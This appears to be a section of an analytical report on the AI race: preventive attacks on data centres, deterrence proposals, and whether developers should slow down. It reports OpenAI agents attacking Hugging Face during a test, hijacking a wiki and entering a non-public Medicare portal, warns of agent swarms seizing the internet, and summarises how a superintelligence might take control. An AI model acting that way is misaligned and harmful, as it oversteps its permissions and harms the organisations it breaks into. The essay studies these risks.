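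The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. In the simpler of these, a player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In the analysis they had planned, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

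The evidence on falling behind is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of playing unsafe by about 26 percent, but only after both players had played safe, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe. Players get ahead by playing unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put them there.

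Experiments with online volunteers can show that people respond to an opponent's risks when a race rewards them for it, but they are a poor guide to how much risk a company would take. Each player risked a few pounds over about 20 minutes. A company, unlike the players, has safety staff, regulators, investors and a reputation to protect, and some of these would slow it down while others would push it to hurry. The volunteers also risked only their own earnings, whereas the disasters in the theoretical models hurt everyone. Hill and Stein's biologists are a closer comparison in one respect, because they were professionals with careers at stake, and they too worked faster and less carefully on the most promising projects.

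The experiment also cannot show whether knowing the gap makes people more careful. The screen showed both players' positions in every round, so nobody raced without knowing who was ahead.

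## Could an AI lead provoke a preventive attack?

A government that expects to lose a race for powerful AI can attack the other side's projects before it loses. The leader may also have a reason to attack, since a large enough lead might let it disarm its rival or keep it from catching up. Most writing on these dangers concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence would do nearly all of it far better.

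Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as part of its wider conflict with the United States. Some American analysts have considered attacks meant specifically to stop a rival's AGI. Jacob Stokes of CNAS wrote in 2026 that in some circumstances Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese AGI, perhaps before China had finished building it. He added that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war.

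### Would the leader use a decisive advantage?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compares a future leader in AI with the United States during its atomic monopoly. He says a human organisation might not use a decisive strategic advantage to take control of the world because it may not value more power enough to gamble for it, it may be unsure what would happen, its members may disagree, or the takeover may do too much harm. Bostrom thinks these reasons might have much less effect on a superintelligent AI that held the advantage itself.

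If people are still in charge, uncertainty about the result of an attack may restrain them most. Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate committee that AGI might reduce that uncertainty. According to The Washington Times (2025), he gave the example of a cyberattack so effective that the enemy could not launch one in return. But that enemy might still have nuclear weapons.

James Fearon doubts that AGI would remove that danger. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that disarming a well-prepared nuclear power would require destroying its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. AGI could improve simulations of it, but they would still rest on untestable assumptions.

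Suppose, using invented numbers, that the enemy has 12 submarines at sea and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of sinking each one. If those chances are independent, there is an 11 percent chance that at least one submarine survives, and one may be able to destroy several cities. If the chance of sinking each submarine is actually 95 percent, the chance that at least one survives rises to 46 percent. An attacker that had never tried this would have trouble telling whether 99 or 95 percent was right.

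Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely, and a state worried about its rival building one could smuggle nuclear bombs into the rival's country instead. He concludes that even a vastly richer state with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. AGI might still help a state defeat a country without nuclear weapons, or seize territory that a nuclear power would not risk a nuclear war to keep.

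He accepts that AGI could make existing nuclear forces more vulnerable until their owners adapted. A leader might try to exploit that period, but it would also need time to turn an AI's weapon design into factories, equipment and trained troops. A seven-month lead in AI models could therefore end before it produced a lead in weapons. This argument is weaker for cyberweapons, which don't need factories.

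### Why a rival might attack anyway

A rival could attack even if Fearon is right, because it would act on its beliefs about AGI. If the leader promised to share the benefits of its AI and leave other countries alone, the rival might much prefer that outcome to a war. But by Fearon's theory of commitment problems, the rival would believe the promise only if the leader would still have a reason to keep it later.

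*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why a decisive advantage would make this problem worse. States usually keep their promises partly because other states can punish them later for breaking them, and a state with overwhelming power would have less to fear from punishment. A financial penalty that seems large today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. The leading state's intentions could also change, because a new government took office or because having so much power changed the people who held it.

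This fear can arise even if the leader isn't planning anything and its AI is safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists preventive war among the dangers that would remain even if developers could make AI do exactly what they wanted. An AI that reliably obeyed the American government might frighten China more than an unreliable one.

The commitment problem is this severe only if AGI would give its owner overwhelming power, or if the rival thinks it would. Fearon's theory underlies the argument for a preventive attack, but he rejects the usual premise that AGI would give its owner that much power.

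### What would make an attack likely?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash list four things that affect whether a government attacks preventively: how the balance of power is about to shift, whether an attack would prevent the shift, what the government would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

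They judge the pressure to attack to be high when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, and highest when leaders also expect these changes to come quickly and the first country to keep its advantage for a long time. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up. Michael Mazarr of RAND expects slow change. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and that many of its benefits will take years to appear.

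An attack's success depends on how concentrated the target is. If AGI requires a few enormous data centres, an attacker could do great damage by hitting them. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spares. Karl Mueller, another RAND researcher, warns in Kreps and colleagues' collection that partial protection may achieve little. An attacker can choose among data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them.

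Even a modest delay might also be enough to make an attack useful to the rival. American estimates of how far the 2025 strikes set Iran back ranged from a few months to two years. In a race where the leader is seven months ahead, a delay in that range could put the rival in front.

The risk to the attacker depends heavily on the kind of attack. Mueller thinks crippling the whole American AI industry by force would take far more than a few strikes with low casualties, so the American nuclear arsenal should help to deter it. But a minor act of sabotage is unlikely to start a nuclear war, and the victim may not be able to prove who did it. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry in return may not work, because a country that is losing the race might be willing to lose its own weaker projects to stop the leader's.

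Finally, leaders have less reason to hold back if they expect the rival to attack them or make extreme demands once it is stronger. China may not see the race this way. Mazarr says most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition in which the practical use of AI matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then make better use of it. If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, sabotage would also interrupt their own progress.

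Burdette and Demelash conclude in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. One possible reason is that a state with a monopoly would have seen what AGI can do and might have used it to build better weapons, whereas a state that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent over a technology that did not yet exist.

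### Belief in AGI

The risk of a preventive attack depends heavily on what leaders believe, so persuading them that AGI will be powerful could increase it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls this a trap for people who advise governments on AI. These advisers want officials to understand what may be coming, but the officials who take it most seriously are also the most likely to consider an attack.

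*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that many officials will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. That would make preventive war less likely, but it would also lead them to underestimate the danger of an AI that escapes control. Officials might still take very large risks if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The paper cites the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war.

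A RAND exercise offers a little evidence about how such beliefs affect advice. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought the first country to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. The exercise can't show that the belief caused the advice, because people who already favour forceful policies may find that belief more convincing. But it does suggest that a government could adopt an aggressive policy with less review than usual, at a time when its assumptions most needed checking.

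### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of attack to prevent a race for AI dominance. Under its system of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI. They might begin with covert operations that spoil a model's training and go on to physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects this should be deterred from making the bid.

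Hendrycks and colleagues partly mean this as a forecast. They argue that a rival will feel threatened whether or not the leader can control its AI, because the leader could use a superintelligence it controls as a weapon, and one it doesn't control could endanger everyone. Their proposed strategy combines the threat of sabotage with efforts to stay competitive in AI and to keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

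Mazarr and two RAND colleagues raised several objections to this plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and he repeats them in his own essay. One is that AI progress has no obvious threshold at which a government should attack. Nuclear powers can agree that a missile launch is an attack, but a new model may be slightly better than the last one at some tasks and much better at others.

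Governments could choose a threshold that outsiders can measure, such as the computing power used to train one model. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed halves every 2 to 2.9 months, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates, a developer that stayed at the threshold for a year could end up with a model that would have needed about 18 to 64 times as much computing power at the start of the year.

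The leader's progress is also hard for a rival to see. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about it would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the leader is close to superintelligence, and the rival's intelligence service is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the leader is close. If the service reports that the leader is close, the chance that it is right is about 17 percent, so attacking would be a mistake about five times out of six. Waiting for more evidence would reduce mistakes, but it might also give the leader time to finish.

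A rival has reason to attack early, because a leader that reaches superintelligence may be able to block any later attack. If the rival can't tell how close the leader is, it has to act even sooner to allow a margin for error. Knowing this, the leader has good reason to hide its progress or hurry. Rehman and colleagues warn that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because MAIM requires each side to stay ready to strike first. Mutual assured destruction worked because both sides could retaliate after an attack, so neither had much to gain by striking first.

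His objection about credibility seems weaker. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But Hendrycks and colleagues stress how easy sabotage would be, and a covert operation against one important training run would not need to hit hundreds of targets. Sabotage would probably only cause a delay, though, and the saboteur would have to keep finding and disrupting later attempts.

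In 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued against relying on promises, on the grounds that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that abandoning MAIM as a policy would remove the danger, because a frightened government can sabotage a data centre whether or not it has announced a doctrine. But the argument doesn't settle when to attack, and a public commitment to sabotage could make a government feel obliged to act on weak evidence.

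### Surviving an attack

*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making attacks less useful instead. The United States would build an AI industry that can survive an attack, and prepare defences against new weapons that a rival might develop with AI. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. It draws on the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a first strike gave each side less reason to fire early.

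Mazarr proposes a similar policy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence on Chinese progress, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He admits that promises alone won't overcome the distrust between the two countries. But Root (2026) uses game theory to study the race in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, and finds that shared risks, such as the misuse or spread of AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

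These strategies don't depend on spotting a threshold in time. They are also useful if AI develops slowly and the main danger comes from terrorists or accidents. But Mueller points out that a country has to pay for most protective measures in advance, and that dispersing data centres or tightening security could slow its own progress.

Resilience also doesn't reassure a rival that fears what the leader will do with its AI. If such a rival learns that it soon won't be able to stop the project, it may attack before the new defences are ready. A leader whose AI seems threatening may therefore have to give other countries evidence that they don't need to fear it, as well as making it harder to sabotage.

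### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could provide that evidence. By restraint, they mean that it would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if its AI made this easy. It could promise this publicly, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, or use hardware that prevents the models from having certain capabilities. An adversary should find a measure more convincing if it makes aggression difficult as well as embarrassing, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China.

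Patell and Guest doubt that such measures would fully reassure a rival that is certain the United States both will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. A real rival would probably be much less certain. It might doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy its adversaries. Each doubt makes an attack less attractive, so the United States would need to do less to reassure the rival.

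For example, suppose a rival would lose 100 units if the United States used a decisive advantage against it. An open attack on American data centres has a 50 percent chance of preventing this, but the rival would lose 20 units from retaliation. The attack is worthwhile only if the rival thinks the United States is more than 40 percent likely to gain a decisive advantage and use it. Covert sabotage has only a 25 percent chance of success, but the rival would lose just 5 units on average, so sabotage becomes worthwhile above 20 percent.

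The table shows how much the United States would have to reassure this rival. The first column gives the chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, and also the chance that the United States will get one if AI can provide it. The other columns give the highest chance of American aggression, once the United States has the advantage, that the rival would tolerate without attacking.

| Chance at each step | No open attack if aggression is at most | No covert sabotage if aggression is at most |
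|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 63% | 31% |
| 60% | any level | 56% |
| 40% | any level | any level |

If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, Washington can avoid an open attack only by persuading it that the chance of U.S. aggression is no higher than 40 percent. If the rival sees a 60 percent chance of success at each step toward that advantage, it won't attack openly even if it is sure that a dominant United States would be aggressive. It might still try sabotage, which would harm it less than a war would and which the United States might never trace. Doubts about the lead therefore protect better against war than against sabotage.

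RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong, or could discourage leaders from taking large risks. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon's chapter, thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives would be more dangerous than AGI itself, because states would misjudge each other. She therefore suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer.

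Kreps and Patell and Guest can both be right about different rivals. Uncertainty makes a rival less likely to attack if it would otherwise be sure the United States was about to dominate it, but more likely to attack if it would otherwise have dismissed the threat. More openness would calm the second kind of rival only if the truth were reassuring, and it could alarm the first kind by confirming how far behind it was.

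A rival may also expect any American advantage to be temporary. In that case, Patell and Guest note, American restraint only has to be believable until the rival catches up or finds another source of strength. A leader that doesn't try to make its lead permanent therefore has an easier promise to keep, and its rival has less reason to attack while the lead lasts.

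## Should an AI developer press its lead, hold it back or spend it on safety?

A company that has trained the best AI model in the world can release it at once, which brings in revenue but lets competitors test and copy it. It can hold the model back and give up the revenue. Or it can delay building the next model while it works on safety, which lets competitors narrow the gap. The leading American companies tried all of these in 2026.

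### What developers have promised and done

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, only to selected security partners. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that by June Amodei was citing it as evidence that the best models endangered banks, infrastructure and national security, and asking for a government agency that could block or withdraw such models. The US government was soon controlling access to Mythos and to OpenAI's Sol, and making up the rules as it went along, according to *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*, an Economist article carried in Hindustan Times. OpenAI also restricted the strongest cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model.

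Restricting a model in this way helps prevent misuse, but it doesn't have to reduce the company's lead. The company can still use the model for its own research, and competitors have less to copy. A promise to stop is a better test of what a developer would give up for safety.

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped this pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One reason for the change is that a pause by a company in second place leaves the most advanced work to someone else. But the top American companies are often only a month or two apart, and none of them can test the others' unreleased models, so a company with this rule could nearly always conclude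 that its lead was too small.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI would first have to judge that a competitor was both close to AGI and trustworthy, and a company that wanted to keep competing could easily deny either.

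### Slowing down by no more than the lead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is the best-known proposal for spending a lead on safety. Amodei wrote it in September for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

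His plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree to limit the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

The second step has a limit. Amodei writes, in a passage that Qian quotes, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He also says that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Most estimates put the lead at well under a year, so by his reasoning democracies can't slow down that long on their own unless they first extend their lead. Amodei wants to do this with tighter controls on chips and better protection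 against theft and distillation. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he expects such measures to widen the lead over the next three to five years. That may be too late if the dangerous swarm is only 6 to 12 months away.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that he called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy".

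China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* explains why Beijing might see it that way. A slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race while the United States was ahead, and Amodei paired his proposal with measures to keep China behind. China also expects its position to improve, partly because it is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. At a summit in Washington in September, Xi Jinping repeated that AI should always be under human control but did not agree to slow down.

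Some Western critics objected to Amodei being the one to make this argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could help keep Anthropic ahead. This is a good reason to want someone else to set the pace, though it doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

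Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be, and how having a slightly better model would lead to military domination. The answers affect how long a slowdown could last. In setting his limit, Amodei treats slowing as too dangerous once China draws level. If a Chinese lead of a month or two would do little harm, democracies could slow down by somewhat more than their own lead.

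### How much delay does a lead buy?

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is seven months ahead, both sides normally make a month's progress each month, and the rival keeps this pace whatever the leader does. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up after seven months. If the leader slows to half speed, it stays ahead for 14 months but makes only seven months' progress, so it also ends up seven months behind its original schedule. At 90 percent speed, it stays ahead for 70 months and still ends up seven months behind. A lead of L months therefore allows L months of total delay before the rival catches up, whatever speed the leader slows to.

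A rival that copies the leader will slow down when the leader does. Let α be the share of the rival's progress that is independent of the leader, and let L be the lead in months. If the leader stops, the rival continues at α times its previous speed and needs L/α months to catch up. With α at 0.5, a leader that is seven months ahead can stop for 14 months before the rival catches up. The total delay is the same if the leader slows down instead of stopping.

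Nobody has measured α, and it probably changes during a slowdown. A rival that has nearly caught up has little left to copy, so more of its remaining progress has to come from its own research. A frightened or ambitious rival might also respond by spending more on research, and would then catch up sooner.

The leader may also be wrong about L. Suppose its lead is equally likely to be three or 11 months, an average of seven. The table shows where the leader would stand after giving up three, seven or 11 months of progress.

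| Progress given up | Lead was 3, α = 1 | Lead was 11, α = 1 | Lead was 3, α = 0.5 | Lead was 11, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | level | 8 ahead | 1.5 ahead | 9.5 ahead |
| 7 months | 4 behind | 4 ahead | 0.5 behind | 7.5 ahead |
| 11 months | 8 behind | level | 2.5 behind | 5.5 ahead |

If the rival is fully independent, the lead is equally likely to be three months or 11, so a leader that plans for the average of seven has an even chance of ending up four months behind. Planning for the average may be the wrong plan whatever the leader cares about most. Each month of delay from the fourth to the eleventh puts the leader further behind if the lead was three months, and is safe if it was 11. If every month matters equally, a leader willing to risk the fourth month should also be willing to risk the eleventh, and a leader that isn't should stop at three.

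The leader can do better by checking the gap as it goes. After a three-month stop, a fully independent rival would be either level or still eight months behind, and the leader should be able to tell which by testing the rival's models. But if the rival kept each new model private for two months, the leader would not see that the rival had drawn level until the fifth month, when the leader was already two months behind. A leader that wants to use most of its lead therefore needs good intelligence and the ability to restart quickly.

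### Limiting research or delaying releases

A ChinaTalk article compares two ways the United States could slow down. The first is to limit inputs to AI research, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate the work. The second is for companies to keep building at full speed but hold finished models back longer for testing. The article concludes that input limits would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, while release delays would probably preserve the true capability gap and might widen it. If so, the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

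Limiting the computing power used for research shortens a lead less than one might expect because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. By the Institute for Progress's figures, doubling computing power is worth about 3.25 months, so American companies that halved the amount they used for research would eventually cut their 13-month lead to 9.75 months. The lead left after distillation is less clear. It would be just under five months if distillation always halves the lead, or 3.25 months if distillation always removes 6.5 months. If the companies instead cut their research computing power by three-quarters, the lead after distillation would be 3.25 months on the first assumption and nothing on the second.

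The case for delaying releases rests on drafting, which is worth about six months to Chinese companies in ChinaTalk's example. If American companies held their models for six months longer, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to learn from. A delay would also protect information that companies can't easily hide after a release. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, customers who use it to write software can see its code and many of its actions, and a competitor can train on both. But a delay can't stop a spy from stealing the model.

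Release delays could also make the lead look smaller than it is. If American models were seven months ahead and their developers held them back for an extra six, the best public models from the two countries would be only a month apart. US officials might then panic even though the actual lead had not changed.

The larger weakness is that a release delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. OpenAI's agents, running on unreleased models, broke into Hugging Face during a test. A company that keeps a powerful model to itself for six more months can also use it to build the next one. Release delays preserve the lead better than input limits do, but they do less to reduce the danger Amodei fears most.

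### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) says the company moved the start from November to January to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving over a hundred more.

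Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic paused new frontier releases until it got better at detecting misuse, and that no safety incident had prompted the training delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the top American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If the delay shortened Anthropic's lead by the full six weeks, the company would lose about 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers, and perhaps all of its lead over its closest American competitor. Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

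The real sacrifice may be smaller, because Anthropic continued small-scale research that could make the later training run more efficient. Pretraining also uses a much smaller share of developers' computing power than it used to. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share at OpenAI and Anthropic combined would fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026, while the share used for later stages of training would rise from about 5 to 55 percent. A company can therefore postpone pretraining and keep improving its existing models.

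Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses any frontier-advancing model to help develop more capable successors. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend it. If a company produced such a model every four months (an invented figure), a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of this work about 12 percent of the time, and a 90-day wait 75 percent. The company could still use the previous model, so research would slow by less than these percentages.

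The new proposals would also require companies to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or start using it internally, and regulators could stop either. This is an improvement on rules that apply only when a model reaches the public, but other governments would find it hard to check, because a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

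Some critics thought the plan was still far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei justifies staying in front by saying that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, in what he calls a race to the top, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set a good example from second place, as Amodei himself partly concedes. If so, the race to the top is a weak reason for Anthropic to protect its lead over other American companies. This objection doesn't affect the argument about China, which is about who would control the technology.

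### The case for pressing on

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump. The argument is strongest if the lead is smaller than it looks. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a secret Chinese project is only a month behind, and that an accident would be ten times as bad as being overtaken. If that project exists, a six-week delay would give it the lead, so the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 1 percentage point. That might be easy if the company has an obvious security hole to fix, but very hard if it has no clear plan for using the time.

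Pressing on also looks better if a lead in capability grows by itself. Windows Central quotes Amodei's earlier argument that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because a company with advanced AI can use it to build better AI. Suppose automated research doubles a developer's speed every six months, and the rival follows the same path seven months later. The lead in time stays at seven months, but after a year the leader gains four times as much capability each month, so the gap in capability is four times as wide. Eventually it might be wide enough for the leader to stop the rival from ever catching up.

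The same acceleration makes slowing down more urgent. After that year, the leader would need less than a month and a half to make the progress that took six months at its starting speed. People who test models would have that much less time for each step. Whether acceleration favours pressing on therefore depends largely on whether AI speeds up safety work as much as everything else.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that a lead of a few months is worth protecting so anxiously. He thinks the real American advantage is computing power, since the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and he estimates this would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that rate, a company that had spent its entire lead could regain a seven-month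 lead in about eight months, provided the rival could not copy it.

Parrack considers what could go wrong, including export controls failing or China pooling its computing power when American companies can't. His estimates are also hard to reconcile with the Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 to one between the top developers. By the institute's conversion, an advantage of 3.5 times amounts to a lead of only about six months. A company that expects to regain its lead should find out which figure is closer to the truth before giving it up.

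### The case for slowing down

Hurrying may not make a developer faster in the end. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Besides attacking Hugging Face, its agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public portal of Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. If a slower pace had prevented all this, OpenAI might have lost no time overall. But better security at the same pace might also have prevented it, so the episode is stronger evidence for taking more care than for slowing down.

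He also argues that a lead is worth little if China can steal it. The leading companies are not on course to protect their models against a determined government, and slowing down would give them time to improve their defences. By delaying a few months, a leader vulnerable to theft may protect more of its lead than it loses.

A serious accident would hurt people who had no part in it, so slowing down benefits the world more than the company that does it. But one company can reduce only its own share of the risk. If three developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is 14.3 percent. If one developer reduces its own risk to 2 percent, the total falls only to 11.6 percent. If all three do so, it falls to 5.9 percent. A company that slows down therefore reduces the total risk only modestly unless others follow, which is the best argument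 for Amodei's second step.

A developer can slow down for safety only while its lead lasts, so it has to choose when to do so. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By the same reasoning, the most useful time to slow down might be later still, when models are more capable and the stakes are higher. Axelrod and Iliev's attacker faces a similar choice, and in their dice example, waiting for the highest stakes did worse than acting at once. A developer that keeps waiting may also find that its rival has caught up, or that its models have become too dangerous to study safely.

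### Is it in anyone's interest to race?

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing is against the interests even of the likely winner, so its case doesn't rely on altruism. At first they grant, among other things, that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that a rival is racing or will race. They then list several separate ways a race could cause a catastrophe, from AI that escapes control to a government that misuses AI it does control. Rejecting one of these dangers is little reason to reject the others, and some could recur long after the first AGI is built.

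In the racers' view, as the paper sets it out, each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The numbers only rank the outcomes, but they can illustrate how added danger changes the choice. Suppose extra risk lowers the payoff from racing by 1.5. A side that races now gets 2.5 if the other holds back and 0.5 if both race. Holding back is then better if the other side holds back, and racing is still better if the other side races. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

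People who favour racing reply that AI might cure diseases and make countries much richer, and that delay would postpone these benefits. They add that safety research may depend on having powerful models to study and to help with the work, in which case slowing AI would slow safety research too. Amodei partly answers the second point in his essay, where he says he now considers existing models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers have plenty to study during a slowdown, though perhaps not everything they will need for later models.

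The harder reply is that the rival will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they doubt that any opponent is, and they argue that a state can influence its rival's decision through cooperation and deterrence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, written with Matthew Rendall, they add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The Brussels Times says that neither Beijing nor Washington intends to slow down. These claims can both be true, because a country may refuse to slow down without racing to superintelligence. Against such a rival, a leader could spend part of its lead on safety and still be ahead. It would have much less time to do so if its own racing, or its efforts to keep China behind, persuaded Beijing to race.
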